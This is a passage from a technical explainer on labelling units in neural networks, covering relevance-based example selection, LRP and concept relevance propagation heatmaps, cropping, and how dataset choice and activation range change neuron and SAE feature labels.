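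The researchers concluded that the watermark wasn't decisive by switching off the 20 filters with the most relevance in the band, one after another, and recording the network's confidence in its four most likely classes after each step. They switched off each filter by setting its activations to zero.

The same procedure gave a different result for a photograph of a surfer, which the network classified as "swimming trunks". The most relevant filters responded to skin, hair and water. Switching off the filters for bare skin quickly reduced the network's confidence.

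Both results come from single photographs, and other filters that respond to lettering may have stayed active in the safe example. A more direct test would be to edit the watermark out of the picture and run the network again.

The researchers also used relevance to search for other watermarked classes, by looking at the classes for which filter 361 is most relevant. They checked the results with conditional heatmaps, which show where in each image the filter's relevance comes from. It came from the lettering for classes such as "whistle" and "can opener", from the whiskers for "puma", and from the web for "spiderweb". Because whiskers and webs are legitimate features to use, the researchers suggest correcting the problem class by class instead of deleting the filter.

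### Are the examples better?

Most of the evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the method. They argue that relevance is less sensitive than activation to the choice between sum and maximum. For channel 323 in "features.28", three of the four possible scores select images with a maritime theme, but maximum activation mostly selects the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126 in "features.26", the sum of activations selects round shapes and orange things, while the other three scores select bow ties and neckties.

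Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the sum and the maximum agreed more often for relevance than for activation. Relevance and activation also selected quite different images. Even when both used the sum, their top sets overlapped by less than 30% on average.

A stable reading can still be inaccurate. To support the maritime reading of channel 323, Achtibat and colleagues point out that the channel is most relevant on average for classes such as "scuba diver" and "sea snake". This argument is circular because it uses relevance to confirm a concept that was identified using relevance.

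Two filters in the first layer of a bird classifier provide better evidence. The images that most activate filters 38 and 55 are green, but the examples chosen by relevance for filter 55 are yellow. First-layer weights apply directly to pixel colours, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on relevance. Both filters have large weights for green, but filter 38 suppresses red while filter 55 suppresses blue. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so it activates filter 55 and not filter 38. The relevance examples therefore reflect a real difference that the most activating images don't show. But "yellow" alone would be a poor label for filter 55, which also responds strongly to green.

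Some of the benefit may come from sorting images by class rather than from relevance itself. When the class is fixed and few layers lie above the unit, ranking images by relevance and by activation should give similar results. Listing the mop images that most activate filter 361 might also have revealed the watermarks. A fair comparison would give both methods the same class information, but Achtibat and colleagues don't report one. Their user study compared the complete method with ordinary heatmaps, not with examples chosen by activation.

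Later work suggests that relevance hasn't replaced activation for choosing examples. In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues select examples by activation, and use relevance to crop the images and to measure how much each unit contributes to a prediction. Four of them, including Dreyer, had helped develop relevance maximization.

Relevance is also used to generate synthetic images. *VITAL* (2025) points out that activation maximization doesn't discourage irrelevant activations in the layers below the target unit, so unrelated content can appear in the image. The method weights the activations in those layers by their relevance to the unit.

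### The choice of propagation rule

A more basic objection is that the result depends on how relevance is split. The proportional rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Alternatives include the ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator; the z⁺-rule, which counts only positive contributions; and the flat rule, which gives every input an equal share.

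For the neuron with contributions of 6 and −1 and a relevance of 5, the rules give these results:

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | −1 |
| z⁺ | 5 | 0 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All three rules conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to tell which one is right. Achtibat and colleagues follow an established recommendation to use the flat rule for the first layer, the z⁺-rule for the other convolutional layers, and the ε-rule for the fully connected layers near the output. The reason is that the ε-rule alone tends to give noisy results in very deep networks.

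*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) gives this objection a mathematical form. It proves that choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference, a set of proportions taken from the forward pass. The reference determines how relevance is divided. But the theorem doesn't single out a correct reference or guarantee that the result reflects how the network works.

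It is difficult to settle the matter by testing which rule describes the network best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different criteria can rank the same two explanations in different orders. One criterion measures how well an explanation predicts the change in the output when the input changes. Others measure what happens when one removes the most important parts of the input, or keeps only those parts.

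LRP can also assign different relevances to two networks that compute the same function but arrange their layers differently. The usual remedy is to rewrite the network in a standard form before applying LRP, for example by merging normalization layers into their neighbours.

When labelling a unit, it makes sense to repeat the ranking with a second rule. If the same images stay near the top, the choice of rule matters little for that unit. Xiong and colleagues also point out that earlier LRP methods don't guarantee comparable values in different layers. This affects comparisons between units more than the ranking of images for a single unit.

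### Transformers and language models

LRP needs a suitable rule for every operation in a network. This seriously limited its use on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to score the attention heads of a translation model. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and skipped the MLP blocks. This left a significant gap for labelling, because a language model's neurons are in its MLP blocks.

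In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which has rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related version that needs one backward pass, with small changes at the nonlinearities, attention layers and normalization layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that versions of LRP for transformers had neglected the relevance of a token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works through the individual operations that a program records during the forward pass, so it doesn't need a new design for each architecture.

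The architecture objection is therefore weaker than in 2022, but it hasn't disappeared. In January 2025, Dreyer and colleagues wrote that conditional heatmaps were not yet available for vision transformers, so they used enlarged activation maps instead. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with removing one part of the input at a time and finds that the two can disagree.

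In a language model, each possible next token is an output, so relevance maximization could produce a separate set of passages for each token. This might have helped with the Llama neuron that promotes "John". Its passages about password cracking and the fourth Gospel look unrelated as inputs, but both should rank highly for that output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B. The feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but it has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

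Independent comparisons of relevance maximization with activation maximization are hard to find. As the nearest evidence, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels based on top-activating passages with labels based on a unit's effect on the output. It uses two methods to measure that effect. VocabProj calculates from the unit's direction which tokens it promotes or suppresses. TokenChange sets the unit to a high activation on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In each case, a language model turned the evidence into a label.

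They then tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit if the label was right and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit and, separately, two random units. A language model then picked which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being correct.

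Labels from top-activating passages did better on the input test than labels from VocabProj or TokenChange, but generally worse on the output test. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 86% of the labels from passages passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For one set of SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, 49% passed the output test, compared with about 56% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Labels that combined all three sources consistently did better on both tests than labels from any single source.

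For example, one feature activated mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promoted words about war. Together, these suggest a more specific concept, found in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

These results support the idea behind relevance maximization, that top activations show only part of what a unit does. They don't test the method, because neither VocabProj nor TokenChange uses relevance to select passages. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of examples. When the sets differ, the label can record both findings. Filter 361, for example, might be labelled "thin white strokes, used mainly to detect lettering".

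## Locating the concept within an example

Most of a reference example has nothing to do with the unit. Achtibat and colleagues report that some of their own examples misled them. In one set, they looked at the red dot on a bird's head and the bright blue spark of a drill. Cropping and heatmaps showed that the filter was responding to the stripes on the bird's breast and to fine, hair-like sparks beside the drill. Another set included a photograph of a field of flowers because of some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner.

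Documents have the same problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores a document for an SAE feature by taking the feature's maximum activation over all the tokens. This is enough to sort documents, but a single word can give a 2,000-token text a high score, and the score doesn't show which word it was.

### Activity, cause and use

"The part that matters" can mean three different things:

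- where the unit is active, meaning the position in its grid or the token with a high activation;
- which part of the input caused that activation;
- which part of the input affected a particular output through this unit.

In a convolutional network such as VGG-16, a unit is usually active near whatever activated it, because each layer combines only neighbouring positions. The attention layers of a vision transformer can bring in information from anywhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes an SAE feature named "Despair" from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one picture, the feature is most active on a patch of background floor, but its activation there is caused mainly by spilled pills elsewhere in the image. An annotator who saw only the active patch might label the feature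 "floor".

Channels that are active in the same place can also affect a prediction differently. In a photograph of a remote control, Achtibat and colleagues found that four of VGG-16's button channels were active in partly the same places, so the activation maps alone would have suggested that all four detect the same thing. But channels 7 and 94, whose examples show round buttons, had positive relevance for "remote control", while channel 357, whose examples show keyboards, had negative relevance and channel 446 had none. For a photograph of a laptop, the pattern was almost reversed.

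### Enlarging the activation map

The simplest way to show where a channel is active is to stretch its grid of activations to the size of the image and lay it on top. Network Dissection does this before comparing the active region with its list of concepts. The overlay needs no calculation beyond the ordinary forward pass.

The result is coarse. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each channel has a 14 × 14 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each activation corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square. Enlarging the grid smooths the edges of these squares but adds no detail. The method also doesn't work for neurons in fully connected layers, which have no grid.

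### Cropping to the receptive field

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect how strongly it activates, so a researcher can remove the pixels outside it without losing anything that contributed to the activation. The researcher finds the position where the channel is most active and crops the image to the receptive field of the neuron there.

Achtibat and colleagues calculate the region with the flat rule of relevance propagation. They start at the chosen neuron and share its relevance equally among all its inputs, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels. Every pixel that receives some relevance is in the neuron's receptive field. If the neuron is near the edge of the grid, part of its field falls outside the image, so the crop may be smaller or rectangular.

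Cropping an example to a neuron's receptive field helps less in later layers. In VGG-16, a neuron in the seventh convolutional layer has a receptive field of 40 × 40 pixels, about 3% of the image. In the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, the field is 196 × 196 pixels, or 77% of the image, so the crop removes little.

In a vision transformer, a single attention layer can extend a unit's receptive field to the whole image. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, therefore distinguish this theoretical field from the effective receptive field, the much smaller region that has most of the influence on the unit. Neither field shows which pixels contributed to the unit's activation in a particular image, so Kim, Han and Kwak calculate an attribution map for each image.

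### Concept relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output score among the pixels, but it mixes the contributions of all the units on the way. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, separates them by adding a mask. The backward pass runs as usual down to the unit's layer. There the researcher sets the relevance of every other unit to zero and lets the pass continue to the input:

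$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j(x \mid \theta), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \in \theta_l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here θ holds the conditions from higher layers, such as the output "dog", and $\theta_l$ is the set of units selected in layer *l*. In layers where the researcher selects nothing, all relevance passes through.

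A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the effect. Let the inputs be $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, with hidden units $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and $h_2 = x_2 = 1$. The output is $h_1 + 2h_2 = 5$, so $h_1$ has a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ a relevance of 2.

Conditioning on $h_1$ means setting the relevance of $h_2$ to zero. Two thirds of the sum in $h_1$ came from $x_1$ and one third from $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives 1. Conditioning on $h_2$ means setting the relevance of $h_1$ to zero. All of $h_2$ came from $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives 2.

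| Explanation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $h_1$ only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Through $h_2$ only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary, through both | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two conditional maps add up to the ordinary one. In the ordinary map $x_2$ looks more important than $x_1$, but for $h_1$ the more important input is $x_1$. Someone who used the ordinary map to label $h_1$ would be looking at the wrong input.

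The mask for a channel keeps every position in that channel's grid and removes all other channels. Selecting several units in one layer works like "or", because relevance can pass through any of them. Conditions in different layers work like "and", so the heatmap for "dog" and "fur" shows only relevance that starts at the dog output and passes through the fur channel.

CRP can also start at the unit itself, using the unit's own activations as the relevance to divide. The map then shows what caused the activation, independent of any output. Kim and colleagues' objection that CRP depends on an output score therefore applies only when it starts at the output. For a single neuron, the two starting points give maps of the same shape, because the maps differ only by a constant factor. If that factor is negative, the signs flip.

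For a whole channel, the activation and relevance maps can differ in shape, because the output may depend on some positions much more than others. For example, filter 55 in the first layer of the bird classifier responds to both green and yellow. In a photograph of a bird with feathers of both colours, Achtibat and colleagues found strong activation on the green parts but the highest relevance on a yellow patch.

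The brightness of a heatmap can also mislead. In the dog photograph, "fur" contributed more to the output than "eye", but its relevance was spread over much of the animal. The relevance of "eye" was concentrated on a few pixels, so they looked brighter. Comparing the contributions of two channels requires adding up the relevance in each map.

A heatmap sometimes covers two different things. Achtibat and colleagues labelled channel 19 in layer "features.28" of VGG-16 "animal in dry grassland". Its heatmap showed relevance on both a leopard and the vegetation around it. They examined the channels in the layers below that passed relevance to it, and found that some responded to leaves and grass and others to spots. This supports a label that mentions both the animal and its surroundings.

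### Masked reference examples

A heatmap can be laid over an example or used to remove the parts it doesn't highlight. Achtibat and colleagues first crop the example to the receptive field of the most active neuron. They then run CRP from the filter's output, smooth the heatmap with a Gaussian blur, and black out the parts of the crop where the heatmap is below 40% of its peak. In the set with the flowers, this left mostly red and orange patches, which made the common colour obvious.

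Dreyer and colleagues use a much lower threshold in SemanticLens. They calculate a heatmap for the position where the channel is most active, blur it, and crop the image to a rectangle that includes every value above 1% of the peak. When they show crops to people, they also darken the parts below 2%. They don't darken crops that they give to another model, because partly blacked-out pictures may be unlike anything in that model's training data.

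The two thresholds can give very different examples. Suppose the attributions along one row of pixels are 0, 2, 60, 100, 45, 0.5, 3 and 0. The 40% rule keeps only the pixels with 60, 100 and 45. The 1% rule keeps everything from the 2 to the 3, including the 0.5 between them, because a rectangle can't have a gap. A faint response far from the main one can therefore make the crop much larger.

Both thresholds are also relative to the peak. An image that barely activates the unit still has a peak, so its crop can look as convincing as one from an image that activates the unit strongly. Printing the activation next to each crop helps distinguish the two.

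These heatmaps take an extra backward pass for each unit and example, so a layer of 512 channels with twelve examples each needs 6,144 passes. An alternative is to calculate a unit's heatmaps only when someone opens its examples.

### Regional relevance and the concept atlas

Instead of asking where one unit responds, a researcher can pick a region of the image and ask which units matter there. The regional relevance of a unit is the sum of its conditional heatmap over the region $\mathcal{I}$:

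$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

Achtibat and colleagues used this sum to find the filters behind the watermark on the safe. In a photograph of a white stork, they compared the beak with a wing. The three most relevant channels at the beak had the labels "red spot", "red-orange" and "red". At the wing, the labels were "parallel lines", "finely lined" and "wooly".

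A concept atlas repeats this over the whole image. The researchers divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, and rank the channels by their regional relevance in each one. They fill each superpixel with the colour of the top channel and add dots in the colour of the second-ranked channel. To keep the atlas readable, they leave blank any superpixel whose average relevance is below a tenth of the highest average. They use averages because concepts spread over a large area would otherwise tend to disappear.

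An atlas is useful for checking labels that someone has already chosen. In the atlas for the northern flicker, "red spot" ranked first or second at the head, as expected, but it also ranked second in part of the tail. The tail feathers there had a red stripe, which fits the label. If the tail had been plain brown, the label would have needed rechecking.

The atlas shows only the channels that the researcher includes. For a photograph of a hedge maze, the five most relevant channels covered the paths and the texture of the leaves. The ordinary heatmap also showed relevance in the trees behind the maze and in two corners, and none of the five channels clearly accounted for it. Achtibat and colleagues suggest ranking the channels again within such regions. An atlas built from single pixels shows smaller details but can be noisy.

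### Vision transformers

For vision transformers, Dreyer and colleagues used enlarged activation maps, which have one value for each image patch. These maps locate the concept correctly only if a unit is active at the patches that cause its activation.

Han and colleagues tested how often that assumption fails. They trained SAEs on the layers of a CLIP vision transformer and traced each activation back to the image patches with AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for attention layers. For the first 100 features in each layer, they compared the most active patches with the patches that caused the activation. Before layer 9, mismatches were rare, and all involved the class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. By layer 22, about 14% of the features were mismatched. The researchers judged these cases by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective.

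They also ran an insertion test, adding patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. Patches ranked by attribution restored it much faster than patches ranked by activation, with a modest gain even for features that were active in the right place. A few patches on a blank background make an unnatural image, but this was true for both rankings, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference.

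An enlarged activation map is therefore probably good enough for most features in this model, but badly wrong for a minority in the later layers. It is hard to tell from the map alone which features those are. AttnLRP is now a better option if there is enough compute for the backward passes.

Locating a class-token feature requires attribution, because the class token has no position in the image. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to link each class-token feature to the patch features that support it. It then changes the patches along a feature's direction and reconstructs the image so that people can see the change.

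### Windows and markers for text

For text, a window around the token with the highest activation takes the place of a crop. Meng and colleagues show up to 18 tokens on either side. They put double square brackets around that token, and angled quotation marks around every run of tokens with at least 60% of its activation. If an active token is only a space or a line break, they replace it with a visible placeholder. They remove duplicate windows and keep up to twelve for each feature.

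These markers show where a feature is active, which may not be what caused the activation. Take this sentence:

> Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891, and she studied physics there.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on "she", 7 on "studied" and 4 on "physics". The brackets go around "she" and, with a threshold of 6, the quotation marks go around "she studied". The feature may represent Marie Curie and be active on "she" because the pronoun refers to her. This is possible because the model's attention layers have access to the earlier part of the sentence when it processes "she". Judging by the markers alone, though, "feminine pronouns" would seem a reasonable label.

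Replacing "Marie Curie" with "Aunt Margaret" tests this. If the activation on "she" drops to near zero, the name was part of the cause and the label "feminine pronouns" is wrong. If the activation stays at 10, that label looks better.

The words after "she" can't have contributed to its activation. Most language models are causal, meaning each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Meng and colleagues include this point in their instructions to a language model that screens labels. The 18 tokens after the peak can still help a reader understand the passage.

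The same instructions warn against confusing a token with its neighbours. If a feature peaks on a digit just before two closing brackets, "closing parenthesis" is the wrong label. A correct label would describe the feature as active on the token before the brackets.

A window can also leave out the cause. If Curie's name appears 50 tokens before "she", an 18-token window will not include it. Longer windows reduce this risk but take longer to read. Attribution could pick out the earlier words that matter. Han and colleagues suggest extending their method to text, but they tested it only on images.

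Many features remain hard to interpret even with windows and markers. Meng and colleagues checked 200 features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B by hand and found no coherent pattern in the top examples for 155 of them. Some of those features may have had causes outside the window, but the check didn't distinguish them from features that have no single concept.

### How a wrong crop leads to a wrong label

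The crop largely determines which labels an annotator will consider. If it is in the wrong place, as with the floor in the "Despair" example, the true concept may not be visible. If it is too large, the annotator still has to guess which part matters, and people tend to notice whatever is most striking.

A crop that is too small is harder to spot, because the cropped image seems to isolate the concept. Han and colleagues describe a feature for a roaring face. Attribution showed that it depends on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth, although it seems at first to respond only to the mouth. Examples cropped to the mouth would suggest the label "open mouth", which would wrongly predict a strong activation for a dentist's photograph of teeth.

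Even a well-placed heatmap may not show which concept a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues found that several of the most relevant channels for a koala were located on its face, but they couldn't tell whether three of these responded to the fur, the eye or both. For a photograph of a lampshade, the heatmaps of several channels didn't point clearly to any one part.

### How far to trust a heatmap

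Achtibat and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people understand a model. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and had to say whether the border had influenced the model. Each explanation method had its own group of 25 people, recruited online.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
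|---|---|---|
| CRP heatmaps with reference examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are older methods that give one heatmap for each prediction. With integrated gradients, participants did about as well as by guessing but were the most confident, at about 77%. Confidence was almost as high with CRP, at 76%, but participants rated its explanations the least clear. How clear or convincing a heatmap seems is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps.

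CRP had a large advantage in this study, but the participants given CRP also saw reference examples, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the heatmaps. Participants also knew which cue to look for, and finding a known cue is much easier than naming an unknown concept.

The choice of attribution method also matters. In Han and colleagues' insertion tests, AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates importance by hiding different combinations of patches. Kim and colleagues found integrated gradients the most faithful for a different task, measuring how much a concept in one layer influences a concept in a later one. The same three researchers ran both comparisons while developing their own explanation methods.

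For a single unit, one can check a crop by running it through the network. The crop should stay at its original size and position on a neutral background, because enlarging it could change what the unit responds to. If the activation is almost as high as for the full image, the crop contains enough to activate the unit. If it drops sharply, the crop is missing something important, such as the eyes and nose when it shows only the mouth. One can also cover the same region in the full image, and if the activation hardly changes, something elsewhere in the image is also activating the unit.

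## What the strongest examples leave out

A good crop shows which part of an example matters, but it can't make up for examples missing from the list. The top nine images usually come from a single dataset, all activate the unit very strongly, and often share several properties.

### A different dataset can suggest a different concept

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activate neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. They began with 164,246 questions from Quora. The top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meanings of songs, including Eric Clapton's "Angel", so "questions about song meanings" seemed like a safe label.

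They then used the same model to search 58,645 passages from Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from online novels. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for neuron 221 began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket.

To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction, and some were random sentences. The annotators didn't know which kind they were looking at. Two people judged each set:

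| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across four datasets (the fourth was a larger sample of Wikipedia), each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. More worryingly, the sentences that activated random directions most strongly shared a theme as often as those for real neurons. These directions are random mixtures of neurons, and nobody has a reason to think they stand for anything. A clear theme is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a role of its own.

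One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each dataset covers only a small part of language. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the top sentences from Quora and from Wikipedia lie in different regions of the activation space.

Another is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar content. If one question about a song ranks highly, other questions about songs tend to rank highly too, and together they look like a concept. In support of this, the researchers found that the top sentences for neurons with a pattern were closer to one another than those for neurons without one.

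The last explanation is that people see patterns too easily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set on average and another reported 1.6.

Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers divided sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce in all four.

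One recommendation is to test an interpretation on several datasets by repeating the whole ranking on different kinds of text and checking whether the same label still fits. If it doesn't, the label may be too narrow, or the unit may need more than one.

### How much a second dataset can settle

The BERT experiment used one activation per sentence from an old model, so its numbers may not apply to today's SAE features. But Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with SAE features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They labelled features using examples from four collections: the Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, and computer code. They then scored how well each label fitted. The highest-scoring features differed between collections.

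Some of this is expected, because a feature for programming syntax should look clear in code and obscure in an encyclopedia. But the results also differed between the Pile and C4, and subject matter is unlikely to be the cause. By one measure, the ten best features in these two collections overlapped less than two random selections would. Even drawing a new random sample of examples from the same collection changed the ranking.

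When a second dataset suggests a new concept, the cause may be noise. A useful control is to split the first dataset in half and rank the examples in each half separately. If the two halves already suggest different names, a different name from another dataset is weak evidence of a new concept.

Differences between languages are easier to overlook. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels for SAE features of Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without loss, so a test can change the script while keeping the words and their meaning the same.

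Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. If the labels were right, these features should also have been active on the Serbian translation. They were inactive on it up to four times as often as on a reworded English sentence, and inactive on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. Karne treats the fourfold gap as an upper bound because the selection favoured English and Russian. That bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts.

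The labels don't show these gaps. Someone who used a "violent content" feature to monitor a model might miss violent content in Serbian. Adding Serbian text to the probing dataset would expose the gap, but someone would have to think of doing so. A more modest solution is to record which languages and kinds of text the examples came from.

Researchers can also vary the examples they already have. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) takes a neuron's top passages and hides one token at a time to see which tokens matter to the activation. It then uses BERT to suggest likely replacements for those tokens and runs the altered passages through the model. If a neuron still responds to "except" when the word before it is replaced with several others, the activation doesn't depend on that particular word.

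Foote and colleagues used the results to build a graph for each neuron that predicts when it will activate strongly. They built the graph from half of the neuron's top 20 passages and tested it on the other half. In the first layer of a six-layer model, the graphs found 85% of the strong activations, and 74% of their positive predictions were correct. In the last layer, these figures were 67% and 45%. Replacing words can show that a label is too narrow, but it is unlikely to reveal a concept unrelated to the starting passages. Foote and colleagues also note that they studied only the text that activates each neuron most.

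### What weaker activations show

A unit may respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to something else when it is weakly active. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, a unit's top images were much less useful for identifying images that activated it even slightly less strongly.

The simplest remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* divides a feature's activating examples into ten groups of equal size, from weakest to strongest, and takes ten from each group to test a label. It also reports that labels written from the whole range tended to be too broad, while labels written from the top examples were more specific but missed more of the inputs that activate the feature, particularly those that activate it weakly.

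One likely reason is that most activations are weak. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, with an activation below 2 on 900 of them and between 2 and 10 on the other 100. If the passages are sorted by activation into ten equal groups and ten are sampled from each, 90 of the 100 sampled passages will be weak examples. An annotator has to find a name that covers all 100, and may end up with something like "descriptive text".

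Splitting the activations into five bands of equal width (0–2, 2–4, and so on up to 10) and taking ten passages from each gives a sample in which 40 of the 50 passages have an activation above 2. This sample is better for naming what the feature clearly responds to. Groups of equal size are better for checking how often the label is right, because they reflect how the activations are distributed.

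A test that uses only top examples can't reveal the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier user studies for this reason in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

### A label for each band

Researchers can label each band of activations separately instead of looking for one name that covers them all. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) does this for image networks. Its method extends Network Dissection, which matches a channel to a fixed list of concepts using only the channel's highest activations.

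One method first sorts a unit's nonzero activations into five bands with k-means, a standard way to group similar values. For each band, it then searches for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matches the regions where the activation falls in that band. A full search took more than an hour per unit for the highest activations alone. A shortcut that estimates which combinations are worth checking brought this below two minutes.

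In a ResNet-18, neuron 455 responded to streets in every activation band, though the settings became more specific as activation rose. Neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. A label based only on the top band would summarize neuron 455 fairly, but not neuron 368.

However, the labels for the lowest bands can be misleading. These bands often got labels such as "black or blue or grey", which many different neurons shared. La Rosa and colleagues found labels of this kind in every band when they ran their method on untrained networks, so the method returns them when activations have no pattern. In the trained network, they accounted for 93% of the lowest bands and 37% of the second-lowest, but almost none of the top three.

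This comparison with an untrained network is worth copying because a search for the best available label always returns one. A label for weak activations therefore means little unless it differs from the label that random weights would produce.

The middle bands often had general labels such as "building" or "sky", while the top band's label named a particular object. The researchers call this progressive specialization. They also noticed that the weaker activations tended to surround the object that caused the strongest ones, so some cases may have a simpler explanation. A position next to an aeroplane has part of the aeroplane in its receptive field, so the aeroplane may make it weakly active, and the method would still label that position "sky".

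La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study had found 31% by looking only at the highest activations. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective. The comparison is also uneven, since five labels are more likely to include unrelated concepts than one.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts in language models tend to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. For a known concept, the method calculates the range that contains most of the neuron's activations. A researcher can then change the neuron's activation only when it falls within that range, leaving its other activations unchanged. This works well only if the ranges are separate. If legal text gives activations from 4 to 7 and medical text from 5 to 8, an activation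 of 6 could come from either.

### Several concepts at the same strength

When a unit responds equally strongly to two concepts, bands don't help, and it makes more sense to group the examples by content. Suppose 30 of a unit's 40 strongest images show cats, including the top nine, and the other 10 show cars. An annotator who sees only the top nine will write "cat", but one who sorts all 40 into groups of similar images will see both concepts.

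*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents an automatic version for language models, with three steps:

1. Take 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, spread evenly over that range. This gives more variety than the first 20 excerpts, though it leaves out weak activations.
2. Turn each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Then use k-means to sort the embeddings into five clusters.
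3. Give a language model the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask for one label per cluster.

PRISM always uses five clusters, so even a unit with one concept gets five labels. It therefore compares the labels. The unit probably has one concept if they are nearly the same and several if they are very different. One unit got "units of time" in almost every label, while neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL got labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. OpenAI had earlier marked this neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

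To check the labels, the study measured how often a text written to fit a label activates the unit more than an unrelated text does. A useless label would score 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that produces one label per neuron.

This comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. In a control where the researchers gave neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the average label scored 0.52, but the best of five scored 0.65. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above that, so at least one of its labels is usually good. But the average PRISM label scored 0.65, about the same as the single label from the earlier method, so a user who receives five labels can't assume that all of them are right.

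PRISM had no clear advantage for SAE features. Its best labels scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and 0.54 on Gemma, while labels also based on a feature's effect on the output scored 0.57 and 0.58. All four scores are close to 0.5, so they are weak evidence of which method is better.

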